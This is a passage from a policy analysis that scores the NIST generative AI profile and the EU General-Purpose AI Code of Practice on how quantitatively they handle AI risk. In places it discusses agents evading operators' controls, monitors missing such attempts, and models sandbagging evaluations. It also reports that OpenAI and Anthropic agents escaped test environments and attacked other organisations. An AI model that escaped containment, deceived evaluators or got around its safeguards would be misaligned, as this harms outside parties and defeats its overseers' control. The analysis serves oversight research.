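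MS-1.1-009 would need the least rewriting to become a supporting requirement. It suggests that developers track the risks they can't measure quantitatively and explain why they can't. An outsider could inspect the list, and readers of a risk estimate would learn which risks its total leaves out. The action partly addresses completeness uncertainty, and it scores 2.

NIST accepts resource constraints as a reason for not measuring a risk, so a developer could list an expensive test as impossible. NIST also suggests including unmeasured risks in "marginal risks", which usually means the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it. The action gives no method for adding an unmeasured quantity to a measured one. A stricter version could require the developer to report an upper bound on each unmeasured risk, or to state that it has no such bound.

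### Validity and its limits: MEASURE 2

NRC staff objected when a note in the nuclear standard applied an hourly failure rate to operation at power without stating the assumption. MEASURE 2.5 addresses the same problem for AI. It describes a system whose developer has shown it to be valid and reliable and has documented how far the results generalise. It scores 2 for uncertainty because the limitations must be documented. The matching action, MS-2.5-001, suggests that developers avoid extrapolating from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments". It scores 1 because it produces no record for a reviewer to inspect.

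Action MS-2.6-007, which scores 2, suggests regularly evaluating whether people can get around safety measures. One developer could follow it by asking two employees to try for an afternoon and another by paying 50 specialists for a month, and neither would have to report a success rate.

Some actions under MEASURE do call for numbers. MS-2.7-005 includes the false positive and false negative rates of methods that identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks. It scores 3 on safeguard effectiveness, but only for this kind of safeguard. The action sets no sample size, so a developer could test a detector on 20 images, find no errors, and still be unable to rule out a true error rate of 14% at 95% confidence. With 1,000 images and no errors, the upper limit falls to 0.3%.

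MS-2.11-002 is more specific than most of the profile's actions. It suggests field tests to measure how likely people are to see biased content, names fairness metrics such as equalized odds, and describes having people label a sample of real traffic. Researchers had worked on these measures for years, which may explain why NIST could name them.

MS-2.13-001 comes closest to the nuclear requirement for a statistical representation of uncertainty. It suggests measurement error models for pre-deployment metrics, with documented estimates of their bias or variance. It also covers construct validity, or whether a metric measures what it is supposed to. The action scores 3 on uncertainty because two reviewers would agree on whether the file contains an error estimate, even if they disagreed about validity. NIST tags it for confabulation, information integrity and harmful bias, but not for CBRN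 or information security, where an error in a test could matter most.

### Go, no-go and halt: GOVERN 1.3

Acceptance criteria appear mainly in GOVERN 1.3. GV-1.3-002 suggests minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria, which the organisation reviews when deciding whether to deploy. The developer chooses the thresholds, so requiring a model to refuse half of all dangerous requests would satisfy the action. It also doesn't require the developer to set the threshold before seeing the test results. It scores 2.

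GV-1.3-003 has a useful rule on timing. It suggests that before developers start building a highly capable model, they make a plan to test it periodically for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities. The action does not define "highly capable" or specify how often to test, so it also scores 2.

GV-1.3-007 suggests a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses "unacceptable negative risk". A reviewer can check that a plan exists, which earns a 2, but the action does not specify what would trigger the plan. MG-2.4-004 suggests setting specific criteria for deactivating a system, in line with the organisation's own risk tolerances. Both actions therefore depend on a limit that the developer sets. The developer would set that limit under MAP 1.5, which is one of the subcategories without actions.

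### Testing and incidents: Appendix A

Appendix A gives background on the working group's four topics. Its wording is mostly "can" and "may", so it scores 1 at most. According to NIST, good results on exams designed for humans don't guarantee that a system is valid or reliable in the fields those exams cover, and laboratory tests may not carry over to real conditions. Field tests with large groups of users can estimate how likely a harm is. NIST doesn't suggest a group size, and a field test would reveal little about a harm that happens once in ten million uses.

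The appendix states that no formal channels existed for reporting incidents, and that organisations "could consider" writing guidelines. GV-4.3-002 in the main tables is more practical, and suggests agreeing on the minimum contents of an incident report. It gives nine example fields, including the date, a description, the impacts and the people affected, but none records how much people used the system. Twelve incidents in a million uses would therefore look the same as twelve in a hundred million, although the rate is 100 times higher. A drafter could fix this by adding a field for the number of uses.

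Three other actions in the profile each score 2 on one element. GV-3.2-005 suggests threat modelling, which counts towards scenarios. MS-1.3-003 suggests that people who run structured feedback exercises should not have worked on developing the same model. This counts towards independent review, although they review the model and not the risk estimate. MG-3.1-003 suggests reassessing risks after fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), which counts towards updating. Fine-tuning is a better trigger than the "business conditions" in ISO/IEC 23894.

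The table collects the main items. "Outcome" marks a subcategory, which describes a state and gives no instruction, and "suggested" marks an action.

| Item | Quantity named | What the text leaves open | Element | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP 5.1 | Likelihood and magnitude of each impact | Unit, period, method | Parameter estimation | 2 (outcome) |
| MP-5.1-002 | Rank by likelihood and impact | How to combine the two | Parameter estimation | 2 (suggested) |
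| MS-1.1-009 | None | Effort needed before calling a risk unmeasurable | Uncertainty | 2 (suggested) |
| MS-2.5-001 | None | What counts as narrow or anecdotal | Evidence about the model | 1 (suggested) |
| MS-2.6-007 | None | Number of attempts, attackers' skill | Safeguard effectiveness | 2 (suggested) |
| MS-2.7-005 | Error rates of content authentication | Sample size, highest tolerable rate | Safeguard effectiveness | 3 (suggested) |
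| MS-2.11-002 | Likelihood of exposure to biased content | Sample size, highest tolerable rate | Parameter estimation | 3 (suggested) |
| MS-2.13-001 | Bias or variance of a metric | Method, largest acceptable error | Uncertainty | 3 (suggested) |
| GV-1.3-002 | Minimum thresholds | Their values and units | Acceptance criteria | 2 (suggested) |
| GV-1.3-003 | None | Interval between tests, size of the tests | Evidence about the model | 2 (suggested) |
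| GV-1.3-007 | None | What triggers a halt | Acceptance criteria | 2 (suggested) |
| GV-4.3-002 | None | How much people used the system | Documentation | 2 (suggested) |

No action calls for adding up risk across scenarios. MEASURE 2.6 comes closest, describing a system whose remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, but none of its seven actions explains how to add up that risk. Quantification and aggregation therefore score 1.

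### Leaving out speculative risks

NIST limited the profile to risks it had empirical evidence for in July 2024 and left out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". None of the twelve risk definitions mentions a model that evades its operators' controls, a central scenario in much work on catastrophic AI risk.

NIST kept CBRN risk on the list but described it cautiously, citing research in which language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. That finding applied to the models of the time, so a standard that builds on it would need an expiry date.

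In a risk estimate, leaving out a scenario has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Suppose a developer's documented risks add up to 1 in 1,000 a year, and experts estimate the probability of an excluded scenario at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 a year. Including that scenario would raise the total by 1% at the low end of the experts' range and make it 11 times as large at the high end.

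There are still good reasons for the exclusion. NIST wrote for any organisation that uses generative AI, and most of them can do far more about leaked personal data than about a future model escaping control. Measurement actions also need evidence, without which an analyst may produce a guess that looks precise. NIST left room for later versions to add risks, and MS-3.2-001 suggests a process for identifying emergent ones.

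The rule suits common harms much better than catastrophic ones, because there may be no evidence about a catastrophe until it happens. A drafter could keep the rule but apply it to each step of a scenario rather than to the scenario as a whole, as in a nuclear probabilistic risk assessment. Suppose tests show that an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) tries to get around its restrictions in 2% of runs, and that monitoring misses 10% of those attempts. Nobody has data on how often a missed attempt leads to serious harm, but the developer could still report that the scenario happens in at most 0.2% of runs, provided the tests resemble real use.

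NIST has since begun to address some of what the profile excluded. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October 2026 NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents in which agents bypass their operators' controls during training or evaluation. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is also considering adding a part to its general incident response guide that would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions by AI. A revised profile could include such scenarios without changing NIST's rule on evidence.

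### Revisions and newer guidance

NIST still lists the 2024 version of the profile on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, where it says it is revising version 1.0 of the framework. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. NIST notes that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. If NIST makes the same edits to the profile, drafters should check what happens to its numerical actions, because all three that score 3 in the table are tagged for information integrity or harmful bias.

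Newer federal documents use different terms because a recent executive order has agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and an "SI evaluation" in its documents is an ordinary AI evaluation.

The centre's newer publications supply some of the missing statistics. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft on running benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), open for comment until 31 March 2026. Princeton University researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents their findings on how reliably AI agents perform.

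Its companion AI 800-3, which NIST announced in *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider range of questions the test represents. Evaluators often confuse the two. If a model gives the same answers every time and gets 70 of 100 questions right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%. If those questions are a random sample of a larger set, its generalized accuracy could plausibly be from about 61% to 79%. A risk estimate usually needs the generalized figure, because attackers won't limit themselves to the test questions.

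AI 800-3 recommends generalized linear mixed models as one way to calculate it. In a simple version, the log-odds that model i answers question j correctly are aᵢ + bⱼ, where aᵢ reflects the model's ability and bⱼ how easy the question is. Treating the bⱼ as random draws accounts for the variation that would come from using different questions. NIST tried the approach on 22 models and three benchmarks and found that it quantified uncertainty more efficiently than methods without regression. A drafter could name this approach as an acceptable method under MS-2.13-001.

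There is less guidance on testing safeguards. The July document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, refers readers to AI 800-2 for agents but excludes safeguard testing and the interpretation of results. Defense One (2026) describes a voluntary NIST testing programme with blind data and common scoring, which will begin with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme could produce comparable figures for what models can do, but its first tasks don't measure how often a safeguard fails.

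For weapons, the useful quantity is uplift, the help a model gives people beyond what they could do without it. CAISSI helped Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, make DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% correctly. Models also answered most of the questions that they had flagged as potentially dual-use. These figures are evidence for one step of a chemical weapons scenario, but they don't measure the probability that a novice succeeds.

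Estimating that chance requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. In November 2026, CAISSI asked for comments on a draft about such evaluations, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Small studies give imprecise estimates. If 9 of 30 people succeed with the model and 6 of 30 without it, the measured uplift is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −12 to +32. A study would need nearly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 20% and 30%.

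NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) describes another piece of draft guidance on technology risks, including AI, that would help organisations quantify risk scenarios in financial, mission and reputational terms. The draft is open for comment until 7 December 2026. Using money as the unit would let a company compare different risks but, like ISO 31000's definition of risk, it can leave out harm to outsiders. Deaths or injuries per year would be a better unit for a public-safety standard.

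## The EU code from risk scenarios to the decision to release

NIST's profile has no actions for the subcategory on whether development or deployment should go ahead. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a rule for that decision in its safety and security chapter. Developers that sign the chapter identify a model's severe risks, develop scenarios for each, estimate probability and severity, and compare the result with their own criteria. They go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. The code uses "will" for every step, but a developer can complete them all without stating any probability as a number.

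### A voluntary code under a binding law

Article 55 of the AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. The code creates no new legal obligations, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, but gives developers a way to show that they comply. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It came out on 10 July 2025, after three drafts and about two months late.

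The chapter's objectives include the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these developers, could therefore agree that a signatory carried out every measure and still find it in breach of Article 55. Developers that don't sign have the same legal duties and must prove compliance some other way.

The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter matters only to developers of the most advanced models, so it has little practical effect on many of the other signatories, which are smaller companies. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta had announced it would not sign. Meta later joined a different EU code,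 on labelling AI-generated content, according to Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*. The large Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). For models that were already on the market, the rules become enforceable on 2 August 2027, according to a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC, *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

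So far the Commission has mostly used these powers to ask questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 6 November it sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their risk assessment (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Some news reports had already called this an investigation in October, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge, described investigations as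 a possible later step (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

The incidents also raised the legal question of whether the AI Act applies to a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to a Commission official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but it will if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The code's commitments cover development and the developer's own use of a model as well as its release, so a signatory could break them at a stage when the official would not apply the Act.

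### "Appropriate" and "state of the art"

Both qualifiers appear throughout the chapter, and its glossary defines them. "Best practice" means the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

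The draft European standard prEN 18228 defines "state of the art" more like the code's "best practice", so a developer could meet the standard's definition with a method that does not meet the code's. The code's definition is also harder to check, because the forefront may be a paper published last month that only a few specialists have read.

These terms could become more precise in two ways. First, signatories have a joint taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. It could agree on common interpretations, much as the nuclear committee answers questions about its requirements. Second, the chapter's introductory recitals allow reliance on international standards that cover its provisions. If someone writes a quantitative risk standard, signatories may be able to use it without a change to the code.

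### Four mandatory risks and a search for others

Under Measure 2.1, every signatory has to identify four "specified" systemic risks, which Appendix 1.4 defines:

- CBRN: the model enables attacks or accidents with CBRN weapons or materials, for example by making them much easier for malicious actors to obtain.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
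- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

Measure 2.1 gets a coverage score of 3 (will) on risk identification because two reviewers could easily agree on whether a developer's file covers all four risks. Unlike a developer that follows the NIST profile, a signatory has to include loss of control even if it has no record of such an event.

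Signatories also search for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. People could disagree about which risks pass these tests. A developer might exclude bad medical advice because older models give it too, while a critic might reply that people trust a more capable model far more. This part of the measure would score only 2.

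### Scenarios and pathways

Measure 2.2 asks Signatories, in a single sentence, to develop scenarios for each risk that are "appropriate", including in their number and level of detail. For cyber offence, one developer might describe only a criminal gang that uses the model to write ransomware, while another describes that attack and eleven others, including one that the model starts on its own during a test. If most of the risk lies in the eleven scenarios that the first developer left out, its estimate will be far too low even if every later step is perfect. The measure scores 2 (will).

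A coverage rule like IE-A5, the nuclear requirement to examine each system, would help. If a published list had three types of attacker and four types of target, for instance, a developer would have to consider twelve combinations and explain any it left out. The glossary already describes one type of attacker precisely, defining "non-state external threats" as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The chapter uses this definition for protecting models from theft, but a scenario could use it too.

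Signatories then collect "model-independent information" (Measure 3.1) from sources such as literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts and expert panels. A risk estimate needs this information as well as the model evaluations required by Measure 3.2. Those evaluations might show that a novice can complete a step of an attack with the model's help, but they don't measure how many novices would try. Measure 3.1 scores 2 (will) on parameter estimation because signatories must gather the data but may choose how broadly and deeply to search.

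Measure 3.3 covers risk modelling, which uses the scenarios and everything gathered so far. The glossary defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk could become real. The code requires these pathways but, unlike the nuclear standard, does not require a probability for each step, so a diagram of boxes and arrows could be enough. The code scores 2 (will) on scenarios.

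### An estimate in words or numbers

Measure 3.4 begins with a strict commitment that Signatories "will estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. Without the text that follows, this would be close to a nuclear requirement.

But the estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and it may be a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. The measure gives three examples: a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of phrases ("probability: unlikely" and "impact: high"), and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

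The first example fits poorly with the opening sentence, because readers cannot recover a probability or a severity from "moderate", which could describe a likely nuisance or an unlikely disaster. The second format separates probability from severity but gives no numerical meaning for "unlikely".

As under ISO/IEC 23894, two developers with similar models could therefore report results that nobody can compare. Only an estimate in the third format could be compared with a numerical limit, and only if it states a time period, which the measure doesn't require. A 1% risk per year is about 3% over three years, so two developers could report the same percentage and mean different risks.

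Measure 3.4 scores 2 (will) on parameter estimation, the same as MAP 5.1 in the NIST profile. It falls short of 3 because the result doesn't have to be numerical.

The code expressly permits qualitative estimates, so the AI Office could hardly fault a developer for using a format that appears in the code's own examples, though it could fault the method used to reach the estimate. There is a weaker argument that the code already requires numbers indirectly. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art risk estimation methods", and a purely verbal method would no longer qualify if the best research on AI risk became quantitative. The recitals support this reading, since they call for interpreting the measures in light of their purpose.

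Signatories must also take serious incidents into account, but the data on them may be poor. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked a full picture, and that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. An estimate based on a developer's incident log would then be too low, and a qualitative estimate would hide this. If the estimate were a rate, a reviewer could at least ask how many incidents the developer assumed it had missed.

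### Tiers that measure capability

Under Measure 4.1, which covers acceptance criteria, signatories define risk tiers, or levels of increasing systemic risk, for each of the four specified risks. The tiers must be measurable, be defined by what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Signatories may add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave or an estimate of the risk. For risks outside the four, they may use other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk.

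A developer can therefore estimate the risk under Measure 3.4 and then set limits that don't refer to that estimate. Models within the same limits can differ in risk, because risk also depends on who can use them. In an invented example, two models reach the same capability tier, and each gives an attacker a 2% chance of success. One is available only to vetted customers, and its developer expects one attempt in ten years. Anyone can download the other, and its developer expects five attempts a year.

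Vetted access: 0.1 attempts a year × 0.02 = 0.002 successful attacks a year, or one in 500 years

Open download: 5 attempts a year × 0.02 = 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one in 10 years

The second model is 50 times as risky as the first, although both are at the same tier. Measure 4.1 requires both developers to justify why their use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and a good justification would mention access. A tier that included a risk estimate would show the difference directly.

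Capability tiers have a practical advantage, though, because a developer can test what a model can do before release but can only guess how many people will use it in attacks. With tiers, engineers also know in advance which safeguards they need to build. It is probably best to use a capability tier to trigger safeguards and a risk estimate to check whether those safeguards are enough.

The chapter doesn't define "measurable". A developer might write that a tier begins when the model gives novices "meaningful help" with a weapon. One reviewer would accept this because a study could measure the help, and another would reject it because nobody has said how much help is meaningful. The tiers must also be "appropriate". The measure therefore scores 2 (will) on acceptance criteria, but a developer could reach a 3 just by naming the test and the result at which each tier begins.

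### A margin without a size and a total without a method

Signatories apply their criteria with a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk. The margin accounts for changes in the risk (such as a model improving after the assessment), weaknesses in the assessment, and safeguards that fail or that someone gets around. This list is sensible and scores 2 (will) on uncertainty, but the measure sets no minimum margin and doesn't require developers to express the margin as a number.

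One way to do so is to work backwards from the tier. Suppose a tier begins when a model succeeds at 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Past tests by the same team understated models' abilities by up to 10 percentage points, and the developer expects a further gain of 8 points before the next assessment. The developer would then treat the tier as reached when a model scores 32% (50 − 10 − 8). Stating both adjustments would let reviewers dispute each one specifically.

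Measure 4.1 also requires signatories to determine whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, but the chapter, unlike the nuclear standard, contains no method for adding risks up.

Suppose a developer accepts at most a 0.5% chance a year of a catastrophe from each of the four specified risks, and at most 1% overall. It estimates each risk at 0.4%, which is within the individual limit. If the four are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.996⁴, or about 1.6%, so the model fails the overall limit. But the risks may overlap, since one event can be both a loss of control and a cyberattack. If they overlap completely, the total is only 0.4% and the model passes. To know whether the model passes, the developer would have to estimate the overlap. If it had rated each risk "moderate" instead, it couldn't do this calculation, and it could defend an overall rating of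 either "moderate" or "high". Quantification and aggregation score 2 (will), because signatories must describe and justify how they judge the total.

The chapter also sets no number for acceptable risk. Its glossary defines acceptance criteria as whatever criteria signatories use to decide that a risk is acceptable, but doesn't define "acceptable". One developer could therefore accept a risk 100 times higher than another does, and both could write a justification.

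### Proceeding, stopping and forecasting

Under the decision rule in Measure 4.2, signatories proceed with the development, release or use of a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary they restrict, withhold or recall the model. Unlike the halt plan that NIST suggests, the rule has a defined trigger, the developer's own determination. A reviewer can check whether a positive determination came before the release, but how strict the rule is depends on the criteria for acceptable risk. The rule scores 2 (will).

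The rule also applies if a developer can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable. The forecasts in Measure 1.1 help developers foresee this. For each risk with tiers, signatories estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimates can be time ranges or probability distributions, and signatories must justify them, including their assumptions and uncertainties. If a developer expects to reach the next cyber tier in four to ten months and needs six months to build the matching safeguards, it has to start building them now.

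These forecasts are the only step in the chain where a developer can hardly avoid giving a quantity, because an estimate of when something will happen needs a date or a period. They score 3 (will) on updating, since they indicate when the developer will need a new assessment. Reviewers can also check them later. One common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. A developer that gave a 20% chance of reaching a tier within six months, and then reached it in that time, scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. A single result proves little, but a run of bad scores would justify a larger safety margin, because the margin has to take account of how accurate similar assessments have been.

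Under Measure 1.3, signatories also reassess their whole framework at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market. This deadline also scores 3 (will) on updating, although it applies to the framework and not to each risk estimate.

| Step | Measure | What the text leaves open | Element | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four specified risks | 2.1 | Nothing on which risks to include | Risk identification | 3 (will) |
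| Search for other risks | 2.1 | Which risks count as systemic | Risk identification | 2 (will) |
| Scenarios | 2.2 | Number and detail | Scenarios | 2 (will) |
| Model-independent information | 3.1 | Breadth and depth of the search | Parameter estimation | 2 (will) |
| Risk modelling | 3.3 | Method; whether steps have probabilities | Scenarios | 2 (will) |
| Risk estimation | 3.4 | Words or numbers, unit, period | Parameter estimation | 2 (will) |
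| Tiers and other criteria | 4.1 | Where each tier begins; acceptable risk | Acceptance criteria | 2 (will) |
| Safety margin | 4.1 | Size | Uncertainty | 2 (will) |
| Overall risk | 4.1 | How to add risks up | Quantification and aggregation | 2 (will) |
| Decision to proceed | 4.2 | Strictness of the developer's criteria | Acceptance criteria | 2 (will) |
| Forecast of the next tier | 1.1 | Method, width of the range | Updating | 3 (will) |
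| Framework assessment | 1.3 | Depth of the assessment | Updating | 3 (will) |

### From the third draft to developers' frameworks

METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, published a sample framework that draws mainly on the final code. METR had written an earlier version for the third draft of March 2025, and the two outlines give an idea of what changed. The earlier outline is organised by harm. It starts with known unacceptable risks, the same four now in Appendix 1.4, and how the developer will detect and mitigate them. It has separate headings for estimating risk and for determining what risk is acceptable. The later outline follows the steps of the final code, from identification through analysis to acceptance, and includes estimation in the analysis.

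Estimation and acceptance were already separate tasks in the March draft, and the final text puts them in a fixed order. The change in outline doesn't show that either task became stricter or looser. METR warns that its sample framework may not fully comply with the code and doesn't necessarily reflect METR's idea of a good framework. The sample contains example language and placeholder sections, so a developer that copies it would still need to add its own content.

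OpenAI, a signatory, organises the same material in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document has sections on systemic risk identification, analysis and acceptance determination, followed by risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also covers California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI says that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and that the new document applies relevant parts of it to specific legal obligations. A developer can thus comply by fitting its existing approach to the code's structure. That structure makes the developer's tiers easy to find, but two signatories with identical headings can still set very different limits.

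A framework with a tier for every risk also doesn't guarantee that the developer carries out the assessments. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation concerns California's law, but an EU regulator would have to check for the same failure.

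### Reasons for the flexibility and the critics' reply

The recitals give several reasons for leaving developers so much choice. The best methods for making these models safe are still an open problem, and a developer that finds a more efficient way to reach the same level of safety should be able to use it. Assessment should be proportionate to the risk, and smaller companies may need simpler ways to comply. Because AI develops quickly, a fixed method could soon be outdated. The AI Act also contains no numerical limit on systemic risk, so adding one to the code would look like a new legal obligation.

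These are good reasons not to prescribe a single method or limit, but weaker reasons to accept an estimate without numbers, because a developer that is unsure of a probability can give a wide range. The code already accepts this for timelines, where developers have to forecast AI progress despite great uncertainty. The best defence of qualitative estimates is that a made-up probability can look like a measurement and make a release seem safer than it is. But a developer can make a release seem safe just as easily by calling the risk "low", which gives a reader even less to check.

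Critics worry most about who defines the terms. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office enforces the rules using definitions that it has little power over and that depend partly on developers' own criteria. Developers decide what "safe" means, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and in her view nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without prescribing them.

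Her criticism is only partly right about signatories. They must describe and justify their acceptance criteria in their frameworks and give the AI Office unredacted access. The Office can therefore see many of the choices, but can't easily compare them because each developer picks its own tiers and formats. A taxonomy would help readers understand why two estimates differ, but it wouldn't give the estimates a common unit.

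An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, such as evaluation results, because the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. Such claims are easier to verify when they are specific. An inspector could trace a 0.3% annual risk back to the number of attackers and the success rate the developer assumed, and test both, but would have much less to work with if the developer had only rated the risk "moderate".

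## The EU code on evidence, outside evaluation and reporting

To check a risk estimate, an inspector needs sound test results and a record of how the developer produced them. The EU code covers both in more detail than the estimate itself. Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter covers model evaluations, and Commitments 7 and 10 cover what signatories report to the AI Office, keep on file and publish.

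### Rigour in model evaluations

Under Appendix 3.1, signatories ensure that their evaluations have "high scientific and technical rigour", which means internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary by Samwald and colleagues defines each property and lists ways to show that an evaluation has it.

| Property | Definition | Examples of ways to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting, with no flaws in method that could undermine them | Large enough samples; statistical significance and power; keeping test data out of training; re-runs under varied conditions; agreement between annotators |
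| External validity | Results are calibrated well enough to stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test | Documenting the test environment, its differences from the real world and its diversity |
| Reproducibility | The same data, code and conditions give consistent results | Reproduction by third parties; secure release of data and code to the AI Office; public tools and standards |

Only the definitions are binding. The examples follow the words "may be shown by, e.g.", so a signatory that never calculates statistical power (the chance that a test detects a real effect) can claim internal validity on other grounds. Reviewers could easily disagree about what counts as "as accurate as scientifically possible", so the appendix gets a coverage score of 2 (will) for evidence about the model.

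Even a developer that uses the examples can report uninformative figures. Suppose two chemists grade the same 100 answers from a model as dangerous or harmless. They give the same grade to 90 answers, but they agree on only 5 of the 15 that at least one of them called dangerous. If each chemist calls 90 answers harmless, they would agree on about 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. A supporting requirement would have to name the statistic to report as well as the topic.

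Re-running a test with different styles of prompt shows how much the score depends on the prompt, which adding more questions can't show. With 1,000 questions and one style of prompt, a score near 50% has a margin of about 3 points either way. If other styles of prompt give 42% and 61%, the choice of prompt adds far more uncertainty than the limited number of questions.

External validity matters most for a risk estimate because the analyst has to apply a test result to the real world. But under the code, a developer can show external validity by documenting how the test differs from real conditions, without measuring how much those differences affect the result. For example, if a developer reports that its simulated company network had no security staff, readers learn that real attacks would be harder, but not whether they would succeed half as often or a hundredth as often.

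### Matching the attacker's skill

Elicitation is the technical work of bringing out everything a model can do. Appendix 3.2 calls for at least state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk that testers miss an ability or that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately doing badly (sandbagging). Signatories may adjust the model's computing time, give it tools, fine-tune it or improve the prompts.

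At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation skills of the people who misuse the model in the developer's scenarios, and they must test the model as it is expected to be used, including with the tools that products built on it will provide. If a signatory knows that developers of similar models already connect them to a web browser, it must test with a browser too, unless it can exclude such use.

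Giving a model as many attempts as an attacker would make raises its measured success rate. If a model solves a hacking task in 10% of attempts, someone who makes five independent attempts has a 41% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁵). Evaluators call this measure pass@5. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' published testing practices with Appendix 3.2, includes pass@5 results in CBRN evaluations and flexible token limits in cyber evaluations. The right figure for a risk estimate depends on the scenario, because a hacker usually knows within minutes whether an attempt has worked, while a failed step in making a weapon could waste months.

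Developers write the scenarios that set the minimum for attackers' skills, which weakens this requirement. A developer whose scenarios include only amateur attackers has to match only amateurs' skills, although the general duty to use state-of-the-art techniques still applies. Appendix 3.2 scores 2 (will) on evidence about the model.

### Safeguards that may stop working

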